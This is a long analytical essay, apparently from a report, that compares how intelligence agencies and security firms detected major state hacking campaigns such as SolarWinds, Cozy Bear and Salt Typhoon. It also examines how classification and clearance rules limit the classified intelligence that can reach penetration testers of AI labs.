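Evidence suggests that BYZANTINE CANDOR and APT1 were the same group. A State Department cable from November 2008, which WikiLeaks later published, linked BYZANTINE CANDOR to hackers in Shanghai and to the Chinese army's Third Department, its signals intelligence branch. Unit 61398, which Mandiant identified as APT1, was a Shanghai unit of that department. Mandiant also noted that other researchers called the group Comment Crew. The New York Times wrote in its February 2013 coverage of Mandiant's report that American intelligence agencies had used the name Byzantine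 Candor for the same group. Mandiant and the agencies may still have defined the group differently.

The slides, from 2010, describe how the NSA worked backwards through the computers the hackers used as stepping stones and eventually got into machines the hackers used themselves. There it found stolen data, tools and their source code, and research on possible future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials.

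| Question | The NSA's slides (2010) | Mandiant's report (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Which victims? | The Defense Department and others, with some of the stolen data | 141 organisations in 20 industries, most of them in the United States |
| Which methods? | Tools and source code from the hackers' own machines | More than 40 malware families and a step-by-step account of the break-ins |
| Which people and unit? | The army's Third Department | Unit 61398, and three online identities |
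| What purpose? | Evidence from the group's research and stolen files | A judgement based on which industries the group robbed |
| What next? | Research on future targets | A forecast from past behaviour |

Mandiant came surprisingly close to naming individual hackers. One of the three online identities it described was "UglyGorilla", who had given the name Jack Wang on a Chinese military forum. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 and identified UglyGorilla as Wang Dong. The government may have known that name for years.

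The NSA's clearest advantage was in learning what the group would do next, since Mandiant had no way to read the hackers' notes on the White House. But Mandiant's account is much more useful to a tester, because Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators and described what the hackers did after getting in. They typically packed stolen files into password-protected archives before sending them out, and stayed in a victim's network for an average of 356 days. The NSA may have collected even better material on methods, but its slides focus on the operation's success and contain little that a tester could copy.

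The cable shows that American agencies knew of the group by 2008. The earliest break-in in Mandiant's report dates from 2006, but this doesn't prove that the firm knew first, because investigators often work out the date of a break-in years later. The public learned of the group from Mandiant, a little over four years after the cable.

### What i-Soon's files revealed about contractors

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included sales brochures, lists of victims, and chats in which employees complained about low pay. This time the leak exposed the hackers, so outsiders could check what security firms had worked out from evidence on the victims' side.

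The firms had already seen a fair amount of i-Soon's work. The American firm Recorded Future connected the company with three groups that researchers had previously described separately, RedAlpha, RedHotel and Poison Carp. Natto Thoughts, a research newsletter, had written about i-Soon in October 2023 after finding a lawsuit between it and another hacking contractor. China's use of contractors was also already known.

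The firms had largely missed how i-Soon's business worked. They had tracked its activity in separate groups without showing the public that one company connected them, and they couldn't see its customers. An American indictment in March 2025 alleged that i-Soon charged China's security and police ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The indictment also alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the results, and that it dealt with at least 43 government bureaus.

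This makes it harder to infer the purpose of a theft from what was stolen. If hackers steal a ministry's email, an analyst may reasonably conclude that their government ordered it. But if the hackers worked for i-Soon, a salesman might have been hoping to sell the email to a provincial police bureau. An AI lab could likewise face thieves who take model weights first and look for a government buyer later.

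The files also don't show whether intelligence agencies had missed these things. The NSA might have been reading i-Soon's chats for years, but no leak has revealed what it knew about the company.

### Which secrets leak

These cases are a very poor sample for judging who usually knows first. The NSA slides are from 2010 and the TeDi signatures from about 2013, and security firms have since put detection software on far more computers. A three-year lead over Kaspersky in 2011 is therefore weak evidence of the NSA's lead over Microsoft today.

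Leaks also come from places where somebody stole files or wanted to embarrass an employer, so a well-run hacking unit with loyal staff may never appear in them. The leaked files also favour the agencies in one respect, because nothing comparable to TeDi has leaked from a large security firm. Outsiders can compare the NSA's private list with the firms' public reports but can't see what the firms had in their private files in 2013, and Nazar shows how misleading that comparison can be.

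The signatures that researchers have identified may also be unrepresentative. A signature is easiest to identify when a firm already has a sample of the malware, so the groups that no firm ever saw are the most likely to remain known only by a number on the list. The NSA's lead would be greatest for those groups.

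## Who found the major state intrusions first?

Large intrusions allow a more even comparison than leaked files, because victims, security firms and governments often publish separate accounts of the same events. Leaked files usually show what one side knew years ago. The table compares seven cases by who noticed the intrusion first, what access allowed them to notice it, what others added, and how long it took.

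| Case | Who noticed first | Through what access | What others added | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear at the State Department and the Democratic National Committee, 2014–16 | The Dutch intelligence service, according to anonymous officials | The hackers' own network in Moscow | CrowdStrike found a second Russian group at the committee | Almost no delay at the State Department, most of a year at the committee |
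| SolarWinds, 2020 | The US Justice Department saw it, and FireEye later understood it | Their own networks | Microsoft and the government found more victims, and governments blamed Russia's SVR | About six months from the first sighting to the explanation |
| Russian hackers using Iranian tools and servers, 2017–19 | Unclear, though Symantec was first to publish the takeover | A victim in the Middle East | British and American agencies described a theft from the Iranian hackers themselves | Four months between the two reports |
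| US officials' email at Microsoft, 2023 | The State Department | Its own mailbox logs | Microsoft found the forged logins and the other victims, and the government got a copy of the hackers' server | About a month from the break-in to the alert |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Unclear | Victims' networks, at least in Microsoft's case | Firms and agencies published together | At least two years from break-in to publication |
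| Salt Typhoon, made public in 2024 | CISA or Microsoft | Federal networks, in CISA's case | Court orders gave investigators copies of the hackers' rented servers | Unknown |
| The campaign in 37 countries, made public in 2026 | Unit 42, as far as the public knows | Traces of the break-ins | Little that is public | Unknown |

A government body seems to have noticed first in three of the seven cases, and may have done so in the other four. Only the Dutch clearly did it by spying on the hackers. Three of the government sightings needed no signals intelligence, because the Justice and State Departments noticed something odd on their own networks and CISA was searching federal networks for intruders, much as a security firm does for its customers.

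The table also undercounts intrusions that intelligence agencies found first. Security firms usually want their customers to know what they found, but agencies usually want to keep their discoveries secret from the hackers. The Dutch case is public only because officials talked to reporters.

### Two odd alerts

FireEye, the security firm that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion because it was one of the victims. In late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out. The firm checked anyway and found that the employee hadn't registered the second phone.

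FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. The earliest trace of the hackers was on a server running Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. Mandia told senators in February 2021 that the investigators had to take apart an update containing 18,000 files before they found the hidden program (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December. The next day it published ways to detect the program, which customers had been downloading since March.

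The State Department made a similar discovery in June 2023. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when an unfamiliar program opened a mailbox. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could also have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The hackers had been reading some victims' email since mid-May at the latest, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

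The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence. Buying it wouldn't have been enough either, since the board heard that few organisations studied this enormous log in detail.

Both discoveries began with people who knew what was normal on their own network and took the trouble to check a minor oddity, rather than with threat intelligence about a particular group. That is encouraging for an AI lab, and a tester can easily find out whether the lab's staff would do the same. APT29 is known to enrol its own devices on victims' accounts, so the tester can add a second phone to an employee's account and see whether anybody asks about it.

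FireEye was not a typical victim, though. It had 17 years of records from its own investigations, which helped it recognise the signs of a foreign intelligence service. An ordinary company might have removed the phone and investigated no further. Victims find about half of the break-ins that Mandiant investigates, but Mandia said the other SolarWinds victims did not know they had been hacked until the police or a business partner told them.

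### Seeing it without recognising it

In late May 2020, before FireEye detected the SolarWinds hack, the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion, according to a Wired investigation quoted in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department called in Mandiant, but nobody realised how much the traffic mattered. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, was therefore not quite right when he opened the hearing by saying that nobody had detected the hack before FireEye, including the government with its multibillion-dollar defences.

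Volexity, a smaller security firm, also came close to discovering the SolarWinds compromise. It had been trying to get the same hackers out of an American think tank, where they had gone undetected for several years. In June and July 2020, the hackers broke in for a third time, through SolarWinds' Orion software, SecurityWeek reported. Volexity suspected the SolarWinds server but hadn't worked out how the hackers were using it.

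By the end of July, a government department and two security firms had each come across part of the operation, but each had only one victim to examine. If someone had compared the Justice Department's server with the think tank's, the fact that both ran Orion would have been an obvious lead, and FireEye might never have become a victim.

CISA had the same trouble with Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American telephone companies. Its staff had seen the hackers on federal networks but treated them as a separate campaign. "We saw this before we understood it was Salt Typhoon," Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025, according to CyberScoop. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the sighting didn't stop the hackers from getting into the telephone companies on a large scale. Easterly, who was due to leave office the following week, was presenting the episode as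 one of her agency's successes.

Another account, a New York Times report summarised in GeekWire's *Microsoft credited with spotting sophisticated Chinese hack that hit telecoms*, credits Microsoft. According to the report, Microsoft's researchers noticed unusual activity in 2024 and set off a secret investigation that summer, without which the telephone companies might still not know about the hack. Both accounts could be true if CISA saw the hackers first but Microsoft was first to realise that something serious was going on.

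An official review might have established the order of events, as one did for the Microsoft theft. But the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which affected the work on Salt Typhoon, according to the New Lines Institute's *2024*.

### A camera in the hackers' corridor

The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had much better access than any firm could lawfully get. In the summer of 2014, its hackers broke into the network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow and found the computers of Cozy Bear, a hacking group also known as APT29. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that they also took over a security camera that showed who entered the group's room. The AIVD compared the pictures with photographs of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR ran the group.

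That November the Dutch watched the group get into the State Department's unclassified network and alerted the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. The hackers and the American defenders then fought over the network for about 24 hours. Whenever the hackers connected through a new command server, the Dutch could tell the Americans where it was, and the Americans cut it off. The NSA opened a direct line to AIVD headquarters to get the information faster. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, later said of the hackers that "we could see how they were changing their methods." With this kind of access, an agency can learn an attacker's methods during the attack.

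In 2015, the Dutch reportedly also saw Cozy Bear attack the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party. This time the knowledge helped much less. The FBI telephoned the committee that September, but the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. The committee didn't bring in CrowdStrike until the spring of 2016, and CrowdStrike published its findings that June.

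CrowdStrike was late, but it found a second Russian group that the Dutch apparently hadn't. This group, APT28, had broken into the committee separately that spring. In 2018 American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence, which runs APT28, with stealing the committee emails that appeared online during the election campaign. De Volkskrant blurs the two break-ins when it links the Dutch access to the leaked emails. A camera outside Cozy Bear's room couldn't show what another service's hackers were doing, whereas a firm inside the victim's network could find both groups.

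The evidence for the Dutch account is fairly good but secondhand, coming from six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, and the Dutch interior minister wouldn't address the report, according to Satter and Corder of the Associated Press. Some American officials also had a motive for talking, because they wanted to show that Russia had interfered in the election, which President Trump wouldn't accept. Their leaks angered the Dutch, who became more cautious about sharing. The AIVD's access lasted 1 to 2.5 years and had ended by the time the story came out.

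### When the agencies publish second

In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, warned about Neuron and Nautilus, two hacking tools used by Turla, a group that researchers suspect is Russian. In June 2019, Symantec's *Waterbug* reported that a password-stealing program had reached a victim in the Middle East in January 2018 from a server belonging to APT34, an Iranian group. Symantec considered the program Turla's own and thought Turla had probably taken over the server, but it couldn't tell why.

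The NCSC and the NSA gave a much fuller explanation in October. They had concluded that Neuron and Nautilus were very likely Iranian, according to the NCSC's *Advisory* (2019). Turla had broken into the computers the Iranian hackers worked from and taken lists of their current victims, the passwords to their servers, the code for their tools, and recordings of what they typed. It had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian backdoors to use. The Iranian hackers almost certainly didn't know that Turla was doing this.

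Symantec had found one hijacked server from inside one victim's network, and it could hardly have discovered the rest from there. The agencies didn't explain how they knew, but they credited partners and industry sources as well as their own investigations, so some of the evidence may have come from other victims. Still, somebody evidently knew what Turla had copied from the Iranians' computers. The simplest explanation is that an agency had access to Turla's machines or the Iranians', which would make this another case of an intelligence agency spying on state hackers.

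If so, the four months between the reports are no evidence of who knew first. The agencies may have known for a year or more and stayed quiet to protect their access. Symantec's report may have made it easier for them to publish, because the Russians could then suppose that a security firm had exposed the operation.

The advisory still relied on the firms' research. The agencies linked some of the activity to Iran using internet addresses that private researchers had already associated with Iranian groups. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) cited Symantec to identify the Iranian group involved.

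The advisory describes a clever way into a network, but the method works only if Iranian hackers have already broken in. A tester would therefore find it interesting but not very practical.

It is even harder to say who first found Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into communications companies, utilities and other critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft, Secureworks and the agencies all published in May 2023, and their reports don't establish who noticed it first. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* dates the group's activity to mid-2021, about two years before it was publicly exposed. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

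The agencies were also surer of the group's purpose than Microsoft had been. In 2023 Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. By February 2024 the agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. They may have had secret evidence about the hackers' orders, or they may have examined more victims.

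The theft from the engine maker is modeled on a campaign that Unit 42 described in February 2026. That campaign is the best-documented new case of the year, but nearly all the detail comes from Unit 42, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency was already watching it.

### Tips and joint warnings

In most of these cases, firms and agencies were exchanging information before the public knew of the intrusion. After the State Department raised the alarm in 2023, the FBI gave it details about the hackers and their methods. Microsoft voluntarily gave the FBI indicators and helped it confirm who was responsible. The NSA and CISA joined the department's investigation within days. After the theft became public, Google linked at least one entity associated with the hackers to the group that had attacked Google in 2009.

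The government helped most through the courts rather than through spying. The hackers had rented a server in the United States, and by 21 June, five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft, investigators had used a legal demand to get a complete copy of its disk. The copy led them to another hacked account. Court orders also let the government identify and seize servers that the Salt Typhoon hackers had rented, CyberScoop reported, and information from CISA and tips from industry helped the police get copies of them. Hackers may rent American servers because the NSA can't freely watch them, but the FBI can easily get access to those servers.

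CISA meanwhile did something close to a tester's job by trying to repeat the email theft on a test account. It couldn't forge the logins, because it didn't have the signing key that the hackers had stolen from Microsoft, but it could copy the way they downloaded messages. The experiment indicated that hackers using this method couldn't avoid leaving entries in the log that the State Department had been watching. Investigators later examined the hackers' tools and confirmed that CISA had copied the downloading accurately. Microsoft noticed the experiment, which came up when CISA contacted the company to explain it.

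The exchange was slower than this may suggest. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it was surer of the facts. The law and Microsoft's contracts also limited what it could tell the government about victims without their consent. It gave the FBI a list of the affected American accounts on 10 July, more than three weeks after the first alert. The Cyber Safety Review Board's account is less favourable than that of Easterly, who described cooperation between the agencies and the private sector as "almost seamless", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

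Joint warnings combine what intelligence agencies and security firms know. When CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign agencies issue a warning with technical details, readers usually can't tell which details came from intercepted messages, which from victims and which from firms. This protects the sources, but it also means outsiders can't use the warnings to work out whether the agencies or the firms know more.

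### Purchased data and former colleagues

Governments also buy data from private companies. The alert that exposed the 2023 theft came from logs that the State Department had paid Microsoft to provide. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which General Nakasone confirmed that the NSA buys netflow, a record of which internet addresses connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. The purchases included connections that began and ended inside the United States. The records don't include what anybody wrote, but they could show a victim's computer contacting a server in Virginia, the sort of connection the NSA can't easily watch itself.

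Purchased data makes it harder to compare firms with agencies. If an NSA analyst finds a command server in purchased records, a security firm that subscribes to the same records might find it too. The agency's advantage would then be the other data it could compare with those records, such as intercepted messages.

People also move between government and the security firms. Mandia began his career as a computer security officer at the Pentagon and investigated break-ins for the Air Force before he founded Mandiant in 2004. Shawn Henry, a former senior FBI official, ran CrowdStrike's response business when it investigated the break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, left the firm and later served as deputy chair of the government board that criticised Microsoft, one of CrowdStrike's main competitors.

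Former officials can't legally take secrets with them, but they know how agencies work and whom to call, and they have a sense of which leads are worth following. This probably makes the security firms that hire them better at catching state hackers. It may also give firms and agencies the same habits and blind spots, because some of their staff learned the job in the same place.

### Why the two can't simply be added together

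At the Senate hearing, Mandia said that Microsoft had identified about 60 organisations that the SolarWinds hackers went on to rob or spy on, and that the government knew of about 100. Together the two lists cover between about 100 and 160 victims, because some organisations may be on both. The overlap isn't public, and it must depend partly on how many of the government's names came from Microsoft. Microsoft could see the attack on its customers only once the hackers reached its cloud services, so both lists could have missed the same victims.

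The same problem affects judgements about who was responsible. Suppose an analyst at first thinks the captain's team and some other group are equally likely to have robbed the shipyard. A firm then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the captain's team did it. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If an agency has separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the agency reached its view by reading the firm's report, the odds are still 4 to 1, even though two respected organisations now agree.

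Outsiders usually don't know whether a government that confirms a company's finding has its own evidence or is relying heavily on the company's. After SolarWinds, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company had substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Two months later the American and British governments formally blamed that service, as MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) records. The governments may have had intercepted messages that settled the matter, or they may have relied heavily on what Microsoft and FireEye had told them. Their announcement would be strong confirmation in the first case but would add little in the second.

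Mistakes spread in the same way. Early in the 2023 investigation, Microsoft's advice led the NCSC to suspect that the hackers were stealing login tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. The NCSC spent two days collecting as many devices as it could, but the theory was wrong.

In a less obvious example from the Turla case, the NCSC's early warnings had linked Neuron to Turla, and in June 2019 Symantec still described it as one of the group's custom tools. Symantec used that link to help argue that a certain method of disguising programs was unique to Turla. This part of its argument became weaker when the agencies decided that Neuron was Iranian. Symantec had other evidence, and its main conclusion held up, but anyone who had treated the NCSC and Symantec as independent sources on who owned Neuron would have been too confident.

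In other cases, as with WannaCry, pieces of evidence are more useful together than separately. The Justice Department's odd server meant little until FireEye found the hidden program, and CISA's sighting of Salt Typhoon meant little until somebody connected it with the attacks on telephone companies. Smith complained at the hearing that information about attacks too often stays in silos, in both government and companies, and that only the attackers knew everything they had done.

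Companies and agencies can share everything they know about an intrusion and still lack the most important fact, which is how the hackers did it. Microsoft, the State Department, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the NCSC worked on the 2023 theft. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the hackers had got its signing key, including a dishonest employee and a secret quantum computer. Nine months later it still didn't know which was right, so testers checking whether an AI lab's keys are safe from those hackers have no method to copy.

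## What secret intelligence can lawfully reach a tester?

An intelligence agency sometimes knows how a group breaks in because it has read the hackers' messages or copied their tools. That knowledge can improve a test of an AI lab only if the agency is able and willing to release it, and the tester is allowed to receive it, use it on the lab's systems and report the result. A security clearance only helps the tester receive it. A tester with a clearance may still be unable to tell the lab's engineers, most of whom don't have one, why they should replace a server.

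In December 2026, the NSA told Axios that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was helping the labs defend themselves (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA didn't disclose whether the labs or their testers receive any secret intelligence.

### Who can release a secret

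President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the basic American rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and the official can describe the damage a leak would do. Information is Confidential if a leak would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials given this authority can decide to classify information in the first place.

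Mandiant's own discoveries therefore stay unclassified even if the NSA has the same facts in a Top Secret file. But an official who merely reads a secret can't release it, because normally only the official who classified it, that person's successor or a supervisor can declassify it.

An agency can share classified information only with someone who has a clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a "need to know". Under the order, a recipient has a need to know if someone in the executive branch has decided that they need the information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. An agency would therefore have to decide that testing a lab serves the government and doesn't just protect the lab's property. That is plausible now that the NSA calls the labs' products "the most consequential technology of this era".

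Signals intelligence usually has extra protection as sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. The agency that controls it must approve each reader separately, and people normally read it in rooms approved for it. Intelligence agencies also limit who may share a report, a decision that ODNI's *ICD 710* treats as separate from classification. If the NSA marks a report "originator controlled", the FBI can't show it to a cleared tester without the NSA's permission.

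### Clearing people and companies

A tester needs an employer to request an American security clearance for them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for private employers. The firm must show that the employee needs access for classified work. It may not build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a testing firm can't have staff cleared just because an agency might later share intelligence with them.

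The firm also needs a facility clearance, and it can't apply for one on its own either. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it for work that requires access to secrets. The firm must be organised under American law and located in the United States or its territories. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. The firm needs separate approval to keep secret documents on its premises.

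A lab can't avoid these requirements by hiring a cleared tester. If the lab holds the government contract and the tester is its subcontractor, the lab needs a clearance at least as high as the tester's, even if only the tester sees any secrets. An agency could avoid this problem by hiring the tester directly. A government body that tests labs with its own staff wouldn't need a facility clearance.

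A company also can't get a facility clearance if the government thinks a foreign investor could use its influence to reach secrets, unless the company first fixes the problem. If the investor can't elect a director, a board resolution that shuts it out of classified work may be enough. If the investor controls the company, it may have to hand its votes to American trustees. This matters to the labs because SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Google DeepMind has a different problem, because its headquarters are in London and an office there can't hold an American facility clearance.

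A tester applying for a first personal clearance at Top Secret level can expect to wait about eight months. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, the average wait for company employees in the quarter from April to June 2026 was 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. For Top Secret, the background investigation took 97 days and the decision took another 126.

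The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter official times, 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret ones. Those figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases and the time taken by the decision that follows the investigation. The backlog of investigations also grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. Neither source counts the time a company needs to get its facility clearance.

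The government can grant temporary access while an investigation continues, usually for no more than a year, but the agency that controls the SCI decides whether to accept it. Even CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

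Labs may save time by hiring people who have held clearances. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025. A former officer whose background investigation is still current may regain access quickly, but only with a cleared employer and a new need to know.

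### Ways round a full clearance

Agencies can share what they know in several ways without putting everyone through the full clearance process. One-off briefings and the critical infrastructure programme suit a lab better than the outside testers it hires, but tearlines, public advisories and limited facility clearances are open to both on the same terms.

| Route | What it provides | Could a lab use it? | Could an outside tester use it? |
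|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline | A less secret version of a report | Yes, if it is unclassified and an agency passes it on | Yes, on the same terms |
| Public advisory | Unclassified facts for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| One-off briefing | A few secrets for selected people | Yes, if an agency invites it | Possibly, but less likely |
| Limited facility clearance | Secrets for one contract or situation | Yes, with an agency's sponsorship | Yes, with an agency's sponsorship |
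| Critical infrastructure programme | Clearances and secret warnings about cyber threats | Plausibly | Probably not |
| Provisional Industrial Security Approval | Secret talks about what the NSA needs | Not a large lab | Possibly a small firm, but not for testing labs |

A tearline is a version of a secret report that keeps the substance but leaves out whatever would expose the source. Under ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, an agency should normally answer another agency's routine request for one within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or critical infrastructure. If it refuses, it must give a reason, written or spoken, and the requester can appeal. A lab would first have to persuade an agency such as the FBI to ask on its behalf.

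The directive has a rule that could help testers: agencies must issue unclassified tearlines with unevaluated reports of domestic threats that identify specific methods of attack. But agencies may leave out SCI, information from foreign governments and details about sources, so signals intelligence about hackers' methods may reach the tester only as a vague warning. A tearline can also remain classified at a lower level, and an uncleared tester can't read it.

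Public advisories are the easiest route, because a tester in any country can read and use them. According to GovConWire's *4 Ways Tim Kosiba and the NSA Are Countering the Chinese Intelligence*, the NSA and its British and Australian counterparts published one in April 2026 about the networks of hijacked routers and other devices that Chinese groups use to hide their origin. The NSA also exchanges information with more than 1,000 organisations through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In 2024 the center helped a manufacturer deal with hackers who were exploiting a flaw in its system.

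Agencies can also brief people who don't have full clearances. In February 2018, they used one-day permissions to brief American state election officials. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to uncleared people to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but only what those people need to know, and the information remains classified. That might cover a lab under attack, but it is unlikely to cover a scheduled test. A short briefing can convince a lab's chief executive to spend more on security, but it is much less useful to a tester who needs technical details for six weeks of work and can't take notes home.

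For longer work, an agency can sponsor a limited facility clearance for a single contract or situation. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. The company still has to meet the other requirements, so a limited clearance restricts what it may see more than it reduces the paperwork.

The Department of Homeland Security can give security clearances to people at critical infrastructure companies and share secrets about cyber threats with them. It also does much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. Under the manual, the department chooses the participants. AI is not a separate sector on the traditional American list of 16 critical sectors, but information technology is, so a lab has a reasonable case for joining. A small testing firm would find it harder to argue that it is itself critical infrastructure.

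NSA's *Provisional Industrial Security Approval (PISA)* describes a programme for small businesses that have something the agency needs but no current contract with it. A senior NSA official must recommend the company, which must also have attended one of the agency's briefings for new suppliers in the previous year. A few of its people can then get SCI access to discuss the NSA's needs. The approval isn't a facility clearance, and the access doesn't carry over to work outside the NSA. A small testing firm might qualify by offering the NSA a new tool, but it couldn't use what it learned there to test a lab.

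### A secret about server firmware

In this invented example, the NSA has broken into the laptop of a programmer on the captain's team. It learns that the team can hide a program in the Harrier 4, a server that many data centres use. The program sits in the firmware, or built-in software, of the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. The program survives even if the owner wipes the server's disks and reinstalls everything, and the server's security software probably can't see it.

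The NSA writes a Top Secret report. The FBI asks for two tearlines, a Secret one for cleared staff and an unclassified one for everyone else.

| Top Secret report | Secret tearline | Unclassified tearline |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's team is responsible | A foreign state group is responsible | State hackers may be responsible |
| It uses versions 2.1 to 2.6 of the Harrier 4's controller firmware | It uses the Harrier 4's controller firmware | Hackers may use the firmware of management controllers |
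| A network request with a particular error wakes the program | A network request wakes the program | Nothing |
| The team has used it against an American cloud company | The group has used it against an American company | Nothing |
| The information came from a programmer's laptop | Nothing | Nothing |

The unclassified version is still good enough for a useful test. With the lab's permission, a tester can install harmless altered firmware on one server's controller and see whether anyone notices. The tester can work from public research, such as a December 2021 report by the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz on a malicious program that hid in the controllers of Hewlett Packard servers.

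A cleared tester who has read the full report knows that the Harrier 4 deserves attention, but can't simply build a copy of the captain's program. Anyone who restates classified information in a new form has to give it the same classification. Code that reproduces the secret wake-up request would probably count as a restatement, so the tester couldn't lawfully load it onto the lab's ordinary servers. The cleared tester therefore runs much the same test as the uncleared one, but knows better where to run it.

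Afterwards, the tester can tell the lab's uncleared engineers that she changed the firmware on a particular server and that nobody noticed for nine days. The government doesn't own that information, because it is about the lab's own equipment. She can also recommend comparing every controller's firmware with the manufacturer's copy. She can't mention the captain's team, the vulnerable versions or the wake-up request, or say that the NSA has seen this method in use.

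This makes the advice more work to follow. If 400 of the lab's 10,000 servers are Harrier 4s, the engineers may check 25 times as many machines as necessary, or put off the whole job. A head of security with a clearance could order them to start with the Harrier 4s without giving a reason, if the NSA agreed that the order wouldn't reveal too much.

The tester should settle the wording with the agency before the test begins. A classified contract comes with guidance on which details are secret. If she later writes something that the guidance doesn't cover but that might be classified, she has to protect it as a secret and ask the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. During that time, the lab could have a security flaw that its engineers don't know about.

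A clearance can also restrict the use of material that everyone else can read. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak doesn't declassify a secret, and cleared companies must keep protecting it. If an employee downloads leaked secrets, the company has to notify the government, which then decides how to clean up. The researchers in Budapest could openly study the NSA's leaked list of foreign hacking groups, but a cleared American tester can't treat it as ordinary public research.

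### When the choice of test reveals the secret

Even a carefully worded report may give too much away, because the lab's staff can see what the tester did. Suppose that a tester without secret information would start with the Harrier 4's firmware in one job out of 50, while a tester who had read the report always would. Suppose also that, before the test, an engineer at the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the tester has a secret tip about that server. If the tester then starts with its firmware, the odds rise from 1:9 to 50:9, which is a probability of about 85%.

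The engineer may be loyal and still mention it in a chat that the captain's team is reading. The team would know its hiding place was no longer safe, and might look for the leak. If it replaced the program and the programmer's laptop, the NSA would lose its source. The hackers would have an even stronger clue if testers from several labs suddenly took an interest in the same server.

The best protection is to test the firmware of every server model in every job, so that the tester's choice of what to test reveals nothing. But if the lab has 20 models, this takes about 20 times as much work as testing one, and the secret no longer helps her decide where to look. She could instead pick models partly at random. If she would normally choose the Harrier 10% of the time and the secret raises this to 50%, the engineer's suspicion rises only to about 36%, but she misses the Harrier in half of her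 tests.

An agency could give testers a long list of tests without explaining it. The NSA gave its own hackers such a list, but after it leaked, the researchers in Budapest still identified some of the groups on it. To guard against this kind of deduction, American rules let an official classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a new connection that deserves protection. A list of entirely public tests could therefore itself be classified.

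### Britain and foreign nationals

British testers face similar requirements. They need a sponsor to get vetted, and a firm that keeps secret material on its premises usually needs a facility clearance too. A person normally needs a Security Check for regular access to Secret material and Developed Vetting for regular access to Top Secret material. Applicants are usually expected to have lived in Britain for five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Foreign nationals can be cleared, but some work is open only to British citizens.

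Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose intelligence information without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. The government can extend this rule to an outside tester whose work is connected with the services by formally notifying them. Other contractors commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging. The Act's usual maximum sentence is two years in prison, while an American law on communications intelligence allows ten. Neither country lets a tester reveal a secret just because the lab urgently needs to know it.

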